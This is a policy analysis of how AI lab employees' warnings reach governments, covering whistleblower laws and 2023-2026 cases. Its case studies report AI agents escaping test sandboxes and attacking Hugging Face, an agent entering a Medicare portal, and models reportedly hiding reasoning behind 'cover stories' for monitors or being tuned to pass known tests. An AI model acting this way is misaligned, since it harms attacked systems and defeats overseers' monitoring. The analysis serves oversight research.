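Critics of insider warnings argue that lab employees exaggerate. Many own shares, which are worth more if people believe the company's models are extraordinary. People who already expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to apply for these jobs. Once hired, they work with colleagues who think the same, so ten employees who agree may not have formed their opinions independently.

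Defenders reply that employees know the most about the models and have the most to lose by speaking. The Right to Warn signatories had to ask companies not to take away pay or shares that critics had already earned. An employee who gives up money to speak probably believes what they say. But sincerity does not make a judgement accurate, and Lemoine was presumably sincere when he said that Google's LaMDA was sentient.

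The argument from shares also depends on what the employee says. Claiming that an unreleased model is astonishingly capable may well raise the company's value, but claiming that nobody can control it and that training should stop would more likely lower it, especially at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly. So financial interest explains boasting better than it explains alarm, while belief and shared culture could explain both.

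In some settings, employees face pressure to understate a model's capabilities. When Anthropic surveyed staff on Opus 4.6, a high answer could have brought stricter safeguards and more work for everyone. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw in that survey a "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure", and METR's objections to its wording support that concern. Someone who overstates a model's capabilities in casual conversation may still understate them in a risk assessment.

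The evidence is mixed. Employees' reports of their own productivity look too high, but Anthropic's published figure for its acceleration was slightly below METR's later estimate, whereas a company that exaggerates would be expected to publish a higher one. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey of 349 workers, although their work also involves thinking about AI progress. METR's tentative explanation is that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but it says they may also have overcorrected or do different work. If the first explanation is right, much of the error comes from poor calibration, which people can improve, rather than from motive.

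Comparing people who differ in only one respect would give better evidence. If shares drive exaggeration, employees who have sold theirs should give lower estimates than colleagues in the same team who have not. If belief drives it, new hires should arrive with high estimates and change them little after a year with the models. If staff know more than outsiders, their advantage should be large before a model is released and shrink once everyone can use it. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see what employees see without owning shares in the company. If they regularly reached the same conclusions as employees, the financial explanation would look weak, though a shared outlook could still mislead both groups.

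Surveys could supply some of this if someone other than the lab ran them. Redwood wants a third party to question employees, managers and leaders at several companies, and is most interested in people who have thought carefully about what the question means, even if they are not a representative sample. METR would give priority to managers and to researchers who study productivity, because they may be less biased than people describing their own work. These approaches would select somewhat different people, and trying both would take little effort. METR also hopes to survey the same people again over time. The median participant in its survey predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. Asking again that month would at least show whether people's forecasts match their own later reports, although both could be too high.

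## What stops employees from telling governments

Suppose an engineer at a lab in San Francisco asks an unreleased model to repair a failing program, and the model does it by finding an unknown flaw in another team's server and breaking in. She suspects the model could break into a hospital's systems the same way. Before a government hears about this, she has to conclude the law lets her report it, find someone to tell, accept the possible consequences for herself, and believe reporting will do some good. She can give up at any of these steps without anyone outside the company knowing.

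### When nobody has broken the law

Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations, and building a model that can break into servers is usually legal. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this gap in 2024. One federal law, the Whistleblower Protection Act, does cover warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" that breaks no rule, but only for government employees (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Employees of private companies have to rely on separate laws that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states also protect only reports of violations, with New York as the exception.

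Illegality works reasonably well as a test for fraud, because a bookkeeper who finds false invoices can point to the rule against them. An engineer who finds that a model can hack has learned a fact about a product, and may have no broken rule to point to. The company may later break the law, for instance by lying about the finding to a state office, but a report made then would come too late to be an early warning.

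Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that AI workers could use existing protections for people who report financial irregularities. This has become more realistic at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If a listed lab told investors that none of its models could break into a network unaided, an employee who had seen one do it could report the false statement. She would have a much weaker case if the lab had said nothing on the subject.

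### Who and what the laws protect

California and the European Union have both passed rules that protect AI whistleblowers specifically, and Congress is considering a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
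| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI |
| Where they may report outside the company | The state Attorney General or a federal authority | National authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress |

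SB 53 goes further than most state laws because it protects some warnings about dangers that are legal. But it does so only for a "covered employee", whose job must include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester on the hacking team qualifies, but the engineer who saw the break-in probably doesn't, because her job is writing software. Transformer notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly.

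The engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so if the lab promised a hacking test in its framework and she knows that nobody ran it, she can report that. The narrow definition leaves her unprotected when the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, which will often be the case with a new capability.

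A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, under the same threshold of casualties or damage that applies to the companies' own reports. Someone who has seen one break-in on an internal network would have to work out how it could lead to a disaster on that scale. She also has to choose the right recipient. SB 53 does not name the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the public form for reporting incidents, as a recipient of protected warnings, so an employee who used that form to describe a danger that breaks no law might have no protection.

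The EU directive covers a much wider group of people. The AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, launched a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. However, the directive protects people who report breaches, and here too a capability is not a breach. The engineer could instead report that the company had failed to assess a serious risk, or had misdescribed the model to the AI Office. Even then, European law would probably do little to protect her if a Californian company fired her in California, though a colleague at its Dublin office would be better protected.

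Senator Grassley's US Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would suit her better because it protects employees whatever their job and sets no threshold of deaths or damage. Its weak point is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analysed the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for such protections, and a partner organisation. They support the bill but want Congress to delete that phrase. Federal whistleblower law has never used it, so courts could take years to settle its meaning, and until then a company could present almost any response as appropriate.

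This objection is a little overstated, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond. But that wording also creates a timing problem. On the day of the break-in, the company has had no chance to respond, so strictly speaking the engineer has no failure to report yet. Waiting a month to see what the company does would give her better legal protection but delay the warning.

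The bill would leave many outside evaluators unprotected. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, and Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often test a lab's models through a separate organisation, in a partnership with no paid contract. If such an evaluator reported that the lab had passed on only its reassuring results, the lab could stop working with her organisation, and the bill would not treat that as retaliation. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could have the same problem, depending on their contracts.

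### The bill in Congress

The bill has supporters in both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

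The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to AI. On 14 July, a Senate vote to begin debating it failed, 50 to 46. Democrats opposed the motion, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall funding, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. At the start of November, the Senate had still not begun debate.

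In late September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a vote. Any one senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another bill.

In the House, a separate draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would set up a federal AI framework that includes whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking another bill she wrote with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and if it hasn't passed Grassley's bill by then, a member of the next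 Congress will have to reintroduce it.

### What speaking can cost

Kokotajlo, one of the organisers of the Right to Warn letter, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, Sayidali and colleagues write. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements also seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, according to Transformer.

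Terms like these can keep an employee quiet even if no court would enforce them, because she would risk her savings by relying on a court to reject them. Grassley's bill would prevent any contract from waiving its protections. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to forbid companies from discouraging reports. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, already forbids companies from discouraging tips to that agency. SB 53 already bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures.

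Shares that an employee has not yet earned are harder to protect. Under Grassley's bill, an employee who wins a retaliation case would get her job back, double back pay and damages, but Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab fires an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and was due $3 million in shares over the next year. She wins her case after a year and gets $800,000 in double back pay. If the award leaves out the shares, she is $2.6 million worse off than if she had said nothing. An employee on a work visa could also lose her right to stay in the country, and the bill does not mention immigration status.

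An employee who alleges retaliation would also have to show why she lost her job. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Her former colleagues cannot tell why she was fired either, and the cautious ones will assume it was retaliation.

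Grassley's bill would make a retaliation claim easier to prove, because the employee would only have to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the company acted against her within 90 days of a report, unless the company proved otherwise. The process would still be slow under either rule, because the employee would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor and could generally go to court only if 180 days passed without a final decision.

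In other industries, the fear of retaliation has often proved justified. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the ranges allow for cases with missing information). Harassment was the most common form, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged careers in 43% to 57% of cases and helped them in 17% to 30%.

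The sample is small and comes from public lists of famous whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. Retaliation can help make a case famous, so ordinary whistleblowers may well face it less often. But the sample leaves out people who kept quiet, so it probably understates how strongly fear deters people from reporting.

Beri and Baker also found that social consequences, such as a loss of standing among colleagues, weighed on at least 47% of the whistleblowers. They expect these consequences to be severe in AI because so many people in the industry know each other. An employee who reports her lab may be reporting friends, and future employers may well hear about it before they interview her.

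Anonymity would reduce many of these harms, but only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those were later identified. Famous cases are a poor guide to anonymity, since an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous. Anonymity also protects lab employees less when only a few of them have access to the model.

### Reporting inside the company

Telling a manager is usually less risky than telling a government. A manager can also check the employee's account against the logs and shut off the model the same afternoon, which no regulator can do. But the government learns nothing unless the company passes the information on.

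OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its agreements, and Anthropic has since published one too. Transformer criticised OpenAI's policy for offering few specific guarantees and for routing complaints through the legal team that would have to defend the company against them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants labs to publish the number and outcomes of the concerns employees raise. OpenAI had not committed to this by late 2025, according to Transformer.

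SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and inform officers and directors every quarter. This should make it harder for a manager to suppress a warning. Engineers outside the covered group still depend on whatever reporting channels their company chooses to offer.

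Some companies seem unwelcoming even to questions about whistleblowing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative ran a campaign that asked employees of one AI company whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Karl Koch, the group's founder, said the company sent a cease-and-desist letter, but he declined to name the company. Such reactions also make it harder to find out how many employees are withholding information.

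Going through the company also takes time. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. Transformer's reporter had seen the same pattern in most sources, who raised a concern informally several times, then tried the official channel before approaching journalists or legislators. If the engineer makes three attempts and waits a month for each answer, she reaches an official after three months, when the company's own summary may already be due.

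Most of these whistleblowers made their first report within a year. After a year at the current pace, AI models would handle tasks eight times as long, and the lab might have stopped using the model that worried the engineer.

### Trade secrets

Labs have good reasons to worry about what their employees disclose. A description of how a model learned to hack could be very valuable to a competitor, and it could also help a criminal. Transformer accepts that executives are right to fear staff releasing trade secrets and calling it whistleblowing. Managers also need to be able to overrule people. If every engineer who lost an argument about a launch went to a senator, labs would probably share less with staff, and fewer employees would be able to notice a dangerous capability.

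A confidential report to a regulator puts far less at risk than a leak to the press, and the engineer can describe the break-in without explaining how the lab trained the model. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. To report a danger that breaks no law, the engineer would have to leave out any trade secrets or risk a lawsuit.

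Grassley's bill does not resolve this. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that an employee who disclosed a trade secret had acted unlawfully and lost her protection. Companies can also fairly object that the bill allows reports to any of the 535 members of Congress, because few of their offices have the staff or secure systems to handle an account of a dangerous model. A single technical office with cleared staff would be safer for the company and more useful to the government.

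Gitau and colleagues also want to protect employees who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. The companies' objection is strongest here, because nobody can take back a published hacking method. Campaigners can reply that a regulator who knows the employee has no other option may feel free to ignore her. For early warning alone, governments do not need public disclosure if their own channels work.

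### Whether anyone would act

At least 40% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had doubted that anyone would act on their report. AI lab employees in the United States have some reason for the same doubt. Grassley's bill would protect them when they contact an agency, but it would not oblige the agency to investigate or even reply. Under the EU directive, authorities normally have to tell a whistleblower what they are doing about a report within three months, or six in justified cases, which is still slow for a model that changes every week.

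A busy office can also miss a good report. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite critics who say 30 to 50 people sort such tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person per year. An office for AI would presumably get far fewer, but it would need people who could tell a serious account of a model's hacking ability from a confused one.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from their tip. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with larger shares because AI careers pay well. Such a scheme would do little for early warning, because labs aren't fined for capabilities that are legal to develop. Even when a lab has broken the law, current fines are too small for a share to cover what an employee could lose. A 30% share of a $3 million fine, the highest under New York's law, is $900,000, or about half of what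 Kokotajlo risked.

Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly figures on reports from covered employees. These should give the first official indication of how often employees use the law. They will be hard to interpret, because a year with no reports could mean that the labs were safe or that employees were afraid to report.

### The chance that somebody speaks

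If n people know about a capability, and each independently has a chance p of telling a government, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each employee independently has a 1% chance of telling the government, the chance that at least one does is 26% for 30 employees and 95% for 300. On those figures, a government could be fairly confident of hearing about any alarming capability that several hundred employees had seen, even though nearly all of them would say nothing.

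In practice, employees' decisions are linked. They have signed the same agreements, their savings depend on the same shares, and they have all seen what happened to the last colleague who complained. Suppose that at nine labs out of ten, employees are so discouraged that each informed person has only a 0.1% chance of speaking up, while at the tenth the chance is 9.1%. The average is still 1%. But for a lab picked at random, the chance that anyone speaks up is now 12% with 30 informed people and 33% with 300. At one of the nine discouraging labs, the chance is only 26% even with 300 informed people.

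Employees may also wait for each other to speak, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a report benefits each employee by b, whoever makes it, and the person who makes it loses c. If all n employees who know reason the same way, each will speak with the probability that makes speaking and waiting equally attractive, and the chance that nobody speaks is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If c is half of b, somebody speaks 75% of the time when two people know but only 51% when 30 do, because each person has less reason to take the risk when there are more colleagues to rely on.

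Real employees are less calculating than this. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had moral motives, usually alongside other motives, and someone who feels personally obliged to speak may not wait for a colleague to do it first. But she may assume that the safety team, whose job it is, has already told someone.

Legal protection can raise p, the chance that any one employee reports. If p rose from 1% to 2% for 30 people who decided independently, the chance of at least one report would rise from 26% to 45%. SB 53 can raise p mainly for safety staff, while Grassley's bill would also protect the engineer. One well-known case in which an employee told a regulator, kept her job and saw the regulator act might raise p more than either law, because it would change what everyone at the lab expects at once.

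## How governments learned of capabilities and incidents, 2023 to 2026

Warnings from lab employees reached governments in at least five well-known cases between late 2023 and the end of 2026. No public account of these cases describes an employee telling an official about a specific dangerous capability before people outside the lab had heard of it.

### The Q* letter

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and Reuters' sources said the letter was one of the reasons. They linked the letter to a project called Q*, which could solve some maths problems at about the level of a schoolchild. Language models were then bad at problems with a single right answer, so even this result was notable, and some researchers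 expected the method to become much more capable.

People close to the events disagree about whether the board received the letter. Reuters had not seen a copy. A source told The Verge that the board had received no such letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. In March 2024, a law firm that investigated the firing for OpenAI also concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

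Reuters later reported that Q* had become a project code-named Strawberry, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as o1. The researchers were right that they had found something important, because o1 was OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, and labs have built on that approach since. But it did not threaten humanity, so the letter's warning of danger was wrong, or at least years too early.

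The letter was addressed to the board, so governments presumably learned of Q* from the news, nearly ten months before the public could use o1. That was a long lead, but an official who took the story seriously would have had little evidence to go on. The researchers had seen a model do school maths and extrapolated the danger from that. Nobody in government could have judged that extrapolation without seeing the system or at least its test results.

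### Anonymous interviews and a Senate hearing

The US government next heard insider concerns through a study that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. When the study came out in March 2024, TIME described what some lab employees had told Gladstone in private. One thought their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain the very capable system it expected to build soon. Many technical staff thought that security at the labs was too weak to stop a skilled and persistent thief. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed the lab was tuning its models to pass capability evaluations whose questions it knew in advance.

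Gladstone published these concerns without naming the employees or their companies, which is probably why the employees talked. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that many of them expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. But the anonymity also made the concerns hard to act on. A regulator who read that a lab was gaming its tests could not tell which company to question, unless Gladstone told the State Department more than it published.

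Two years later, the worry about containment looks justified. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their models escaped testing environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. The claim about gamed evaluations is still unresolved.

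William Saunders gave the Senate much of what the Gladstone excerpts lacked, including his name, his former employer and verifiable details. He testified on 17 September 2024, a few days after OpenAI announced o1. His evidence about capabilities came from what OpenAI had already published about that model, so it gave senators no early warning.

Senators learned more about how OpenAI worked from Saunders's *Written Testimony* (2024), which described security flaws he had seen while working there and accused the company of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing. He also wrote that the team responsible for controlling much more capable systems no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. A Senate investigator could have followed up on these claims by asking OpenAI for its access records and testing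 schedules.

Saunders also predicted that OpenAI would miss important dangerous capabilities in future systems, which he called a real risk, though he gave no date. In July 2026, 22 months later, OpenAI disclosed that its long-running model had done things its evaluations had not caught, which is roughly what he had feared. He asked for a clear point of contact in government and legal protection to help other insiders speak. Senator Grassley introduced a bill that would provide the protection eight months after the hearing.

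### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best test of whether lab employees' observations reach a government, because OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble beforehand. Months earlier, two of them had warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the Times investigation, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The employees said no additional security followed.

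In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed that models under test had got out of their sandboxes and reached the open internet by 26 May, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI later conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

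Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An official who had heard from that team on 26 May would have known, 51 days before the public, that OpenAI's models could get out of a sandbox and that the company had not managed to stop them.

As far as is publicly known, no employee told a government about either the poor monitoring or the escape. Twenty House Democrats raised the two employees' emails with OpenAI in a letter of 29 October, but they cited the New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They had probably not heard about the emails from the employees. OpenAI had not told them either. Its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the lead author of the October letter, left out the warnings.

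OpenAI told the Times that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. This response does not address the two employees' complaint, because their warning had reached the executives who could act on it.

OpenAI's staff seem to have missed other signs. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reports that an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence of OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event, though researchers thought the activity went further than the company had described. Outsiders found other incidents too, some of which OpenAI acknowledged only after third parties had reported them publicly. A whistleblower law would not have helped in one case, where the company's employees, according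 to two people familiar with the incident, did not at first realise that their own AI was responsible.

Labs alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents that happen entirely on their own computers, such as the first attempts to get out of a sandbox. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that this is true of labs' safety incidents in general, which is a little too strong given how much Hugging Face and independent researchers uncovered.

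On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details. On 2 September, Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that both companies had sent some information but not enough. In October, the Trump administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). These demands could give officials better accounts of what companies already regard as incidents, but they would not have brought out the emails, which recorded a disagreement about monitoring before anything had gone wrong.

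KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. The company says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers deny giving company secrets to outsiders and say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found they had exchanged disappearing messages with a researcher then at Redwood Research. The public evidence does not settle who is right.

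Whatever the reason for the firings, they matter for early warning because people who had investigated the attack were among the best witnesses an official could have found for an independent account of it. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues were now more afraid to speak. In his October letter, Casar asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

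OpenAI has also worked on detecting such attacks sooner. In late October it said that when it replayed the events of July, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than a live attack because the engineers know what they are looking for. Even if the monitors do as well next time, 30 hours is much less warning than the seven weeks a report in May could have given.

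### The Medicare portal

An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government was told 84 days later, on 10 September, a longer delay than the public had in the Hugging Face case.

Those dates do not show when the developer discovered the access, or whether any of its employees tried to tell someone sooner. If the developer knew in July and spent the summer deciding what to say, any employee who knew could have warned the government weeks earlier, but no earlier warning was possible if the developer found out only in September.

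An employee might also have struggled to work out which government to tell. Neither California's law nor Grassley's bill mentions reports to an Australian ministry, and even a prompt report to California's government would have reached Australia only if an American official had passed it on.

### Two public alarms in 2026

Insiders also spoke publicly that summer, in much larger numbers than before. Lau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. The signatories suggested that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. They wanted the US government to back an international effort to build tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development.

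Only thirteen people had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. Signing was probably safer this time, since executives also signed and nobody had to accuse an employer. The new letter was useful to officials mainly because the number of signatures showed that concern about automated research had spread well beyond a few dissidents. But it was a general appeal, with no unpublished test results for them to check. So far the concern seems justified, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic that autumn.

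It is hard to credit the letter with any official action, since both bills came before it. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models before deployment, and on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Warner's bill appeared on the day OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, so he must have started work on it before he knew whose agents were involved.

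The Axios report of 24 November made more alarming claims. Mills's sources told her that the companies' internal models were far more powerful than anything they had released, and that these models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

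Much less of this is documented. Mills could cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's unreleased model, and the Hugging Face attack. These show that unreleased models can be extremely capable and that at least one has escaped from a test, but not that the newest models are harder to contain than that one, or how often any model disguises its reasoning. OpenAI's July account of its long-running model is better evidence on containment because it describes what the model did. An official would need transcripts and the name of a model to check the claim about cover stories, and the sources' published claims included neither.

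The report also does not establish how widespread the alarm is. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a tiny share of two large workforces, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. It is also unclear how long they had been worried. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among lab staff he knew had begun to change in June, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. His acquaintances may not be typical, but if they are, the public learned of the change about five months after it began.

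OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. Neither reply, as Mills quoted it, disputed the sources' claims about the models.

Six days later the chief executives went further in public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of a new model by at least six weeks, and asked for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily. He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These statements suggest that executives understand the risks,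 though employees could fairly say that asking for regulation is easier than stopping development.

Several members of Congress reacted within days, all Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them. In Mills's follow-up, Senator Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies. Senator Brian Schatz rejected leaving the matter until next year, Senator Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up, and Sanders wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Casar wanted the public to "hear directly from these employees". His proposal would best establish whether the sources were right, because a committee could ask them which model they meant and what it had done.

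The executive branch does not appear to have responded directly to the Axios report by 3 December. That day, the administration's task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord, and they agreed on dates for carrying it out, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by the end of 2026. Each should also announce how it will stop its models from getting into systems "in unexpected ways". That overlaps with the employees' fears, but the accord dates from September, and there is no sign that the report prompted the meeting.

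### What government testers saw for themselves

Britain's government learned from AISI's pre-release tests that Astra could carry out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts. OpenAI had already announced that it was concerned about the model's hacking ability, but because AISI ran its own tests, its staff did not have to judge whether a source was exaggerating or had misread a score. AISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview.

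Government testers can also learn something before the labs do, as AISI and CAISI probably did when they got past the unreleased classifiers. No employee could have warned them about weaknesses the companies had not yet found.

Access of this kind depends on governments as well as companies. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes a reported request in September that the two companies temporarily withhold new models from AISI. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable precaution for the US government, but while it lasts, the British government has to rely on what the companies and their employees choose to tell it.

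The director of CAISI, the American testing body, left in July after three months in the job. By November the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concern that this raised about the body's independence, since it is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Reporting to the White House could help an urgent finding reach someone with authority, but it could also make lab employees warier of confiding in the testers if they think a politician will read what they say.

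A company's announcement of a model can also alarm officials. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) attributes days of round-the-clock worry among senior officials to the preview and staged rollout of Mythos. It relies on anonymous insiders and is a weaker source than the others here. If it is right, the company's announcement caused more activity in the White House than any employee warning is publicly known to have caused.

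### The cases compared

| Case | What insiders knew, and when | What officials received | How specific | Did it prove right? | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* letter | A new method could do school maths, by November 2023 | A Reuters story, 22 November 2023 | Low | An important advance, but not the danger described | None known |
| Gladstone study | Weak security and containment, by early 2024 | Anonymous concerns in a commissioned study, March 2024 | Low, with no lab named | Yes on containment, unresolved on gamed tests | No action traced to a particular concern |
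| Saunders's testimony | Security flaws and rushed testing, before he resigned | Public testimony, 17 September 2024 | High on security, but o1's abilities were already public | Largely, on missed capabilities | A whistleblower bill eight months later, still pending in November 2026 |
| Hugging Face attack | Poor monitoring, months before; an escape from the sandbox, by 26 May 2026 | The victim's disclosure, 16 July; OpenAI's admission, 21 July | High | Yes | Letters from Congress; a federal demand that labs report incidents |
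| Medicare portal | Unclear | Notice on 10 September 2026 of access on 18 June | High | Yes | Unclear |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Concern about automated research, by July 2026 | A public letter, 28 July | Low | Yes, on the pace so far | No direct response known |
| Axios report | Models that are hard to contain, perhaps from June 2026 | A news story, 24 November | Medium, with few details to check | Partly documented | Calls for action in Congress, no direct reply from the White House |
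| AISI's tests of Astra | Strong hacking results, by early August 2026 | AISI's own results, before release | High | Yes, since officials saw it themselves | Unclear |

Governments rarely received information that was both early and specific. Official testing is the main exception. An employee who speaks publicly has to leave out details that could reveal trade secrets or identify her, and officials often need those details. Victims and companies can give precise accounts, but usually only after an incident has occurred.

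Employees also have a better record on safeguards than on capabilities. The people Gladstone interviewed, Saunders, and the two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives all pointed to real weaknesses in security, testing or monitoring. The employees in these cases who spoke about capabilities exaggerated the danger, repeated what a company had published, or made claims that outsiders cannot yet check. Safeguards take less foresight to judge, because an engineer who can get past an access control knows it is weak, whereas the Q* researchers had to guess what their method would turn into.

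The employee warnings usually led to public pressure, with politicians writing letters, introducing bills and making statements. No government is publicly known to have examined or stopped a particular model because one of these employees had warned about it. The warnings may have helped indirectly by making testing and reporting rules more popular, but that effect is very hard to measure.

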